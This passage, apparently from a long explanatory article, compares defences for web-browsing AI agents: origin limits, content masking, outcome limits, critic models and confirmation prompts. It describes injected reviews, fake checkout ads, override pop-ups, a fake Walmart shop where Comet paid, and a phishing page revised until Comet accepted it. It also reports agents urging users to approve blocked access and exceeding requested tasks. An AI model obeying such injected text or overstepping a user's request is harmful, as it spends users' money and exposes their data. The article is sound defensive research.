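Iqbal reports that isolation disrupted 3.7% of the tasks. This figure comes from a language model that judged the plans, since no step was carried out. In 40 tasks, the judge rated the conventional plan appropriate and INTACT's plan inappropriate. Those 40 are 6.5% of the only 611 tasks in which it reached a firm verdict on both plans. The judge used the same model as the planners.

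More than half of the steps missing from INTACT's plans lay outside the chunk that the model chose. On a travel site, for example, it selected one city but missed another whose checkbox was in a different chunk. INTACT also can't compare values across elements, so it is poorly suited to tasks such as finding the cheapest mug.

Planning took a median of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, though it cost less than half a cent. Iqbal estimates that running the model's calls in parallel would cut the time to about 12.5 seconds, but he hasn't built that version.

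INTACT's guarantees cover one page at a time, so they don't extend to attacks that span several pages. They also assume that the site is honest and that no script on the page tampers with INTACT's recording. A decoy can still make the task fail, for instance if its text influences which chunk the model chooses and so draws the agent away from the part of the page it needs.

### Hiding what a site can't vouch for

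Checking which script added content to a page isn't always the right test of whether to trust it, since a shop's own code puts customers' reviews on the page. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) define untrusted content more broadly, as anything the site's owner can't vouch for, whatever its origin.

In their system, released in July 2026, the owner labels the untrusted regions of each page. Before the agent sees the page, the harness replaces each of these regions with a placeholder, which can name the kind of content it hides, such as "review" or "advertisement". If the labels were correct, the agent on the mug page would see that there was an advertisement but not the words "Continue to checkout".

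When a task depends on hidden content, the agent can send a question about one placeholder to a second model, which reads the content in isolation. The agent must specify the form of the answer in advance: yes or no, a number within a range, a date, or one of up to ten fixed options. The harness discards the second model's reasoning and passes on the answer only if it matches that form.

The guarantee follows from this restriction. Nikolić and colleagues assume an attacker controls the second model completely. Even then, the attacker can only choose among answers the agent has allowed, so an instruction to visit another site can't get through. The guarantee requires an honest site and a correct label on every element.

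It doesn't ensure that the answers are true. In one example, the user wants to invite a colleague to a code project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent, so it goes down the list, asking the second model whether each project is "dotfiles". If an attacker's project elicits a yes, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

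### Results and the cost of a wrong label

Nikolić and colleagues tested the system with three models on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. The agents completed about as many tasks with the system as without it, and the median cost rose by 5% to 84%. About 15% of tasks cost less, perhaps because the agent had less clutter to work through.

On GitLab, a site for managing code, agents couldn't answer questions that required free text, such as which feature a user had requested. Nikolić and colleagues therefore let the second model return text once the user had approved it. Agents then completed as many tasks as they did without masking. However, the guarantee for those answers depends on the user's judgement.

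For the security test, the researchers planted 12 attacks on GitLab, which they strengthened because the original versions no longer worked on recent models. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the attacks succeeded in 17% of cases without a defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with masking. With so few attacks and such a low success rate without a defence, the 0% result adds little support beyond the argument from masking's design.

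When the researchers left unmasked the one element that contained the attack, the attack success rate rose to 6%. This is close to the rate with a warning alone, so a single wrong label can remove most of the benefit of masking.

The researchers needed 15 to 30 rules to label a site by hand. For sites whose owners don't write such rules, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer the labels from the page's structure, with all text removed so that an attacker couldn't influence the model. From their figures, it missed about 7% of the groups of untrusted elements on Booking.com, about 11% on GitLab and none on Reddit. Prismata also has a model infer who wrote each element. Iqbal objects that inferring labels means relying on a model's judgement again, and that owners can't label everything by hand because other companies' scripts add content while the page is running.

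### What gets past all of these limits

The table shows how each of the three designs would handle the mug page. The entries are inferred from how each design works, since nobody has tested the three side by side.

| What the agent meets | Agent Origin Sets, as designed | INTACT | Untrusted Content Masking, with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement in a frame from ads.example | The model doesn't see it | The user decides on any click | The model sees a placeholder |
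| The same advertisement, written into the shop's page by a script | The model sees it as the shop's | The user decides on any click | The model sees a placeholder |
| A review telling the agent to click another button | The model reads it | The review can't cause that click | The model sees a placeholder |
| The shop's own protection plan | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| A false shop that the user or harness trusts | No protection | No protection | No protection |

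The protection plan gets through because each design trusts the site. Nikolić and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that half of internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with good reason not to plant attacks in their own pages. That is a fair argument about injected instructions, but an established shop still has a reason to sell protection plans. INTACT has the added weakness that its model is given no other element's text when it decides on "Place order", so it can't check whether the total has gone above $15.

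User posts are a problem for any rule that applies to a whole origin, because a review on shop.example has the same origin as the order button. Parker names reviews as a source of injected instructions, and Chrome uses other layers to deal with them, including a model that checks each action. INTACT would stop a review from causing a click elsewhere, but it trusts what the site's own scripts deliver, so it would treat a link in a review as the shop's and could follow it without asking.

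Limiting an agent to certain sites does not protect it from a fake shop that gets onto the allowed list. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes a test of Perplexity's Comet on a fake Walmart shop. Guardio sells scam detection, so it has an interest in alarming results. Its researchers generated the shop with a single prompt to Lovable, an AI website builder, and opened it themselves before telling Comet to buy a watch.

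Guardio ran the test several times, and in some runs Comet refused or asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio doesn't say how often Comet went ahead and paid, so the test shows only that this can happen. Although Guardio didn't test origin limits, the result shows why they might not help. The user was already on the site and wanted to buy something there, so a gating function could reasonably classify the site as relevant.

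According to Guardio, the page contained plenty of clues that it wasn't Walmart's. A gating function that receives no page content is protected from injected text, but it would miss all of these clues and have to rely on the address. Chromium's code lists look-alike domains among its reasons for refusing to act on a site, which could stop an agent from using a shop whose address imitates Walmart's. A fake shop at an unrelated address would pass that check. Google's list of dangerous sites, which was active in Comet, didn't flag Guardio's shop.

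In another of Guardio's tests, a fake email from the bank Wells Fargo led Comet to a real phishing page, where it helped the user fill in the login form. Chrome's design would at least check the new origin before opening it. In March 2026, The Hacker News reported a later Guardio test in which a program took under four minutes to revise a phishing page until Comet accepted it. Revising the page would have no effect on a gating function that doesn't read it, but an attacker could try different addresses.

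## What does limiting the outcomes an agent may cause prevent?

An outcome limit is a rule on which effects the agent may cause during a task, whatever the page shows. The user or the harness sets it before the agent reads any page, so a decoy can't influence it. On the mug page, the rule could allow one order from shop.example for one blue mug, costing at most $15 in total and shipped to the user's address. A decoy could still lead the agent to click the wrong button, but the agent couldn't complete any other purchase.

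Let W be the set of origins on which the agent may act, K the kinds of effect the task permits, and C the conditions that the result must meet. If an action a would lead to the state s′, the harness performs it only if all three of these hold:

origin(a) ∈ W

effect(a) ∈ K

C(s′) is true

The first condition is the writable set from Chrome's Agent Origin Sets. The other two cover what an origin limit can't, such as the shop's own protection plan, and have to change with every task. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, a developer can work out which permissions an ordinary app needs from its code, but nobody knows which ones an agent needs until the user has stated the task.

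### Checking the click and checking the result

The harness can check the origin and the kind of effect before each click, but it often has to check the result later, because ticking the box beside the protection plan costs the user nothing until the agent places the order. A harness can therefore let the agent fill the basket freely and compare the whole order with the request just before that irreversible step. An agent that picks the wrong mug then has a chance to correct the mistake.

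Web testers already make such comparisons. *WebTestPilot* (2026) generates code that checks a shopping cart after the tester adds a product. The code looks up each expected product, compares its title, quantity and price, and checks that the subtotal has risen by exactly the price of what was added. The tool is for finding bugs in websites, but the same check would catch a protection plan that raised the subtotal. It would miss a plan that is free for the first month, because the subtotal would still be correct and the code looks up only the products it expects.

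A price limit has a similar weakness. If the mug costs $9 and the plan $4, the $13 total is within the user's $15 limit. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) includes a stricter rule in its instructions to a model that checks an agent's steps before they run. The model marks every item as requested or extra and rejects the step if any item is extra, so it would block the plan at any price.

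Some outcomes depend on steps the agent took much earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the sending tool are both allowed, so only the file's history shows the problem.

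One monitor records which data went into each file and compares the result with the user's restriction. Researchers tested it on two small language models that used tools for email, documents and procurement. When the harness blocked actions that the monitor flagged or couldn't judge, harmful effects fell from 110 of 240 attack runs to 13, while completed harmless tasks fell from 214 of 240 to 206. In a separate test of violations that depended on earlier steps, the monitor caught 69 of 80 with its full record and 16 without its memory of those steps.

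### Deriving the limit from the user's request

In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that limits the outcomes a web agent can cause. It checks the requests the browser sends to a site's server instead of the agent's clicks, because clicks at the same point can have different effects, while an order on Amazon always goes to a recognisable address.

The site's developer publishes an "agent sitemap", which maps such requests to actions like viewing the cart or placing an order. The developer or another trusted party supplies ready-made policies, such as one that allows an order only if the total does not exceed a set amount. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request, selects the fewest policies the task needs and fills in the amounts. This model never receives page content. The user confirms the selection once, and it stays in force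 for the whole task.

An order request on Amazon doesn't contain the total, so the extension has to read it from the checkout page. If the agent changes the quantity and checks out at once, the extension may still have the old total. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk by slowing the agent down. They also count orders, because an agent with a $50 limit could otherwise place two orders of $49. The attackers they consider control content such as reviews, but not scripts in the shop's page. A hostile script could change the total that the extension reads.

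The researchers tested how well three models selected policies on 209 tasks. The models chose exactly the right policies in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. They were less accurate on 32 retail tasks that needed values such as a price limit, getting both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases. In the mug example, a missing or wrong price limit would remove the protection unless the user noticed it when confirming the policies.

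To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues replaced the agent with 12 scripts that attacked GitLab directly, as a completely compromised agent might. The extension blocked all 12, but the task allowed only reading and writing issues, and every attack needed something else, such as creating an access token. The extension would have allowed a harmful comment, because commenting was part of the task. Pages took 7% to 15% longer to load with the extension.

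In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) put the check on the server that receives the request. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of a page, and a note on that page leads the agent to approve another company's access to the user's account. In the other, the agent registers an outside address to receive the account's billing data. Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs.

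Hossen then gave the server a list, fixed before the run, of exactly what the task authorised. The list specified the company and account for an access request, and the receiving address for billing data. The agents still sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, but the server rejected it every time. It accepted the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. When Hossen instead put the same policy in the instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 7 of 10 attacks on the access page still worked.

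A list of allowed outcomes prevents more errors when it names its objects precisely. In one test, the task named the account "Billing Workspace Archive" but the page requested access to "Billing Workspace". Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs, and the server rejected each approval. GPT-5.5 noticed the difference in all eight runs. A limit that named only the company would have allowed the wrong approvals, just as a limit that allows "one mug" would let the agent buy a mug of any color.

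These results show what a correct list can do, but not how often a system would produce one. Hossen's program for deriving the list from a request recognised only the two forms of request in the experiment. The limit also has to hold on every attempt, since the agents sent 103 forbidden requests in those 70 runs. The limit doesn't control what the agent tells the user. In 49 of the 53 blocked runs with the access page, the agent's final report listed approving the access as a next step, so a trusting user might have approved it by hand. The harness itself should therefore report rejections to the user.

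### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome uses a model instead of a fixed list to limit actions. Parker describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks each action the planning model proposes. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered page content, and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If it vetoes the action, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

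A long injected instruction in a review therefore can't reach the critic directly. But Google hasn't said exactly what the metadata contains, and the critic's ability to catch decoys depends heavily on that. If the description reads "click 'Continue to checkout'", it repeats a label the advertiser wrote. The critic can't see the page to check the label, and the user does want to continue to checkout, so the critic would probably approve the click. If the description also gave the link's destination as ads.example, the critic would have a reason to reject the click.

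It also matters whether the description records the click the planner intended or the click the harness is about to make. In Choi and colleagues' fake-review attack, only a description of the harness's click would show a purchase.

Even an accurate description of "Place order" might not reveal the protection plan unless the metadata also lists the basket's contents. Berschadski described the same design in August 2026. Neither Google post gives figures for how many harmful actions the critic stops or how many good ones it blocks.

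### How Prismata narrows the page to the task

*Prismata*, released in July 2026, limits which controls an agent may use, and it doesn't need a sitemap or labels from the site. Because attackers may have written part of the page, it judges each control separately. A model receives the user's task, the control's own text and the chain of DOM elements that contain it, then decides whether the task needs that control, so a review elsewhere on the page can't affect its decision about "Place order".

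Untrusted text can also lie on the chain itself, so a second process reads the chain from the top, one element at a time. It infers whether each part came from the site's developer, a user, a seller on the site or an outside company. A heading such as "Reviews" usually appears before the text it introduces, which lets the process label the section before reading what strangers wrote there. The process can't revise a label once it has assigned it, and no element can have more trust than the one that contains it. Each control gets the lower of the two resulting permissions:

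permission = min(permission from the task, permission from the source)

Another model is given only the task and selects the sources the agent needs. The harness removes content from all other sources and makes any remaining untrusted content read-only. On the mug page, the harness could remove the advertisement and let the agent read the reviews but not click anything in them.

The researchers examined 5,664 saved pages to see how often untrusted text could reach these decisions. Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, 1.2% had a control beneath them, and only 0.1% had one with no earlier clue to the source. This is good evidence that a review rarely affects how the model judges another control, but weaker evidence about fake buttons, because the model always reads a button's own label. If a script added a "Continue to checkout" button to the shop's page with nothing to mark it as an advertisement,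 *Prismata* might treat the button as the shop's own.

In the main test, an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini attempted tasks from WebArena and encountered three kinds of pop-up. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content.

| Pop-up | Attack success without *Prismata* | Attack success with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
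| One-click shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False notice that the task is complete | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Text overriding the agent's instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |

With the defence, average attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. On pages without attacks, the defence lowered the task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, so the agent failed about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise complete. In a smaller test on 20 tasks, adapted versions of the pop-ups succeeded in 65% to 100% of cases without the defence and in none with it. The researchers also tested WASP, an existing set of attacks, but only one of its attacks had worked without a defence, so blocking it adds little evidence that the defence works.

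All three templates were pop-ups written for agents, and the tests included no preselected add-ons. *Prismata* doesn't protect an agent that works from screenshots, and it wouldn't check the total. If the shop had ticked the protection plan in advance, the agent would buy it just by clicking "Place order", which the task clearly requires.

Checking so many elements increased the time spent on model requests from about 1,650 seconds to 4,130 in matched runs on 20 tasks, although some of these requests run in parallel. It also raised the cost of the models from $1.11 to $1.62 with caching. The researchers also compared six labelling models with a human expert on 20 pages. With GPT-5.4 nano, the most precise model, the expert would also have allowed nearly 99% of the elements that the agent kept, but the agent lost 17% of the elements that the expert would have allowed.

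### What a confirmation has to show

Chrome also asks the user to confirm certain steps. According to Parker's December 2025 post, it does so before opening sensitive sites such as banks, which it recognises from a list, and before signing in with a saved password. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or leave the step to the user. In August 2026, Berschadski wrote more firmly that Chrome requires explicit approval for high-stakes actions, including financial transactions and mass emails. To ask before any of these actions, Chrome must first recognise that a button will cause it.

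Before the unwanted order, Claude in Chrome displayed only a message that Claude wanted to click on the website. A useful confirmation for the mug order would name the button ("Place order"), the origin (shop.example), the effect (buying one mug and one protection plan) and the amount ($13). The harness should take these details from the page and the pending request, since a deceived agent may describe its action wrongly.

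Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of such details on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about requests from an agent. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the volunteer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
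| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information helped, but even the best version let through almost a quarter of harmful requests. Stating the combined effect lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, after adjustment, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8.

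The extra refusals would matter more in daily use, where harmful requests are rarer. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, those who saw the short description would approve 5 or 6 harmful requests and refuse about 82 legitimate ones. Those who saw the fullest version would approve 2 or 3 harmful requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones, which means preventing three more harmful actions but refusing nearly 60 more legitimate ones.

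People probably wouldn't stay so attentive, however. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company also showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among the ordinary ones. They caught it only 13.6% of the time, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

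Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that replaces most prompts, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. But the results of smaller studies of other agents are consistent with them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" only to stop the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

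A possible improvement is to ask for approval less often and cover more each time. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, but they evidently read them. CELLMATE takes this approach by asking for a single confirmation before the task. Some agents, including the coding agent Devin, also ask for approval of a whole plan, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). However, a plan for buying the mug can't mention a protection plan that the agent hasn't seen yet, so the harness would still have to check the final order.

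### Which limit stops which decoy?

The table applies both kinds of limit to the mug page. The origin limit lets the agent read and act only on shop.example. The outcome limit here leaves out the origin condition to show what the other conditions add. It allows browsing and one order from shop.example, for exactly one blue mug, at a total of at most $15. The entries are inferred from these rules because nobody has tested the two limits against all five decoys.

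| Decoy | Origin limit | Outcome limit | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement in a frame from ads.example | Hides the frame and blocks the advertiser's page | Allows the click but blocks a purchase from the advertiser | Both, at different points |
| The same advertisement, written into the shop's page by a script | Shows the advertisement but blocks the advertiser's page | Allows the click but blocks a purchase from the advertiser or an order with an added item | Both, in part |
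| The shop's protection plan | Allows it, because it belongs to the shop | Blocks the order, because the plan is an extra item | The outcome limit |
| Review that redirects a click to a real "Buy Now" button | Allows it, because the review and button are on shop.example | Blocks the order if it contains the wrong item or repeats an earlier order | The outcome limit |
| Decoy on shop.example that only wastes steps | Allows it | Allows it, because nothing changes | Neither |

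The scripted advertisement shows why the harness should check what a click does as well as where the button came from. If the button opens the advertiser's page, an origin limit can still block that page. If the script adds a second mug to the basket, everything happens on shop.example, so only a check of the order will catch the extra mug.

For the review, the result depends on the task. If the user asked for a summary, the outcome limit would permit no purchases, so it would block the order. If the user asked for the mug and "Buy Now" orders that same mug at an acceptable price, the order meets every condition and goes through. The attacker then gains little beyond making the agent buy before it finishes reading.

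Limiting sites or outcomes doesn't prevent wasted steps, which accounted for the fall in task success in the 2024 pop-up experiment. A cap on steps would limit the waste, but the user still wouldn't get the mug.

A fake shop that the user trusts also meets the conditions if it appears to sell a blue mug for $9. The price limit caps the agreed payment, but the agent still gives the fraudster the user's card number and address when it submits the order form. To prevent that loss, the payment system would have to enforce the limit too, for example with a card number that works for only one payment.

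### Limits that are too tight or too vague

A limit can block the purchase the user wanted. If the mug costs $13 and delivery costs $4, a $15 limit on the total stops the order, although the user may have been thinking only of the mug's price. A rule that allows exactly one item could likewise reject a harmless free gift that the shop adds to every order.

A strict limit blocks more actions when information is missing. Hossain and colleagues' monitor can return "unknown" when its record of earlier steps is incomplete, and the researchers set the harness to block those cases too. When they removed part of the record, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks.

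When a request is vague, the harness has to refuse, guess or ask. Meng and colleagues have it refuse, so "purchase a coffee maker" gets no permissions because it doesn't name a shop. Hossen does the same with a request to complete whatever setup tasks a page lists. Refusing prevents the page from controlling where the user's data goes, but it blocks legitimate setup guides as well as malicious ones, and the user has to restate the request with the exact address.

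A model that guesses what a task needs can allow too little or too much. When a task in Meng and colleagues' tests mentioned the product page of a Sony television without naming a site, the models often chose sony.com. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted sensitive ones that it didn't. Making such a model more cautious overall would reduce the unneeded permissions but leave out more of the needed ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends judging these systems by their wrongful refusals and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

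A loose limit can still allow outcomes the user didn't want. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), participants described agents that did more than they had been asked to do while staying inside the permitted workspace. If the user says only "get me a mug", a harness that fills in a generous budget would let the agent buy the protection plan too. Asking "How much do you want to spend, and on anything besides the mug?" before the agent opens the shop would interrupt the user once, when no page could influence the answer.
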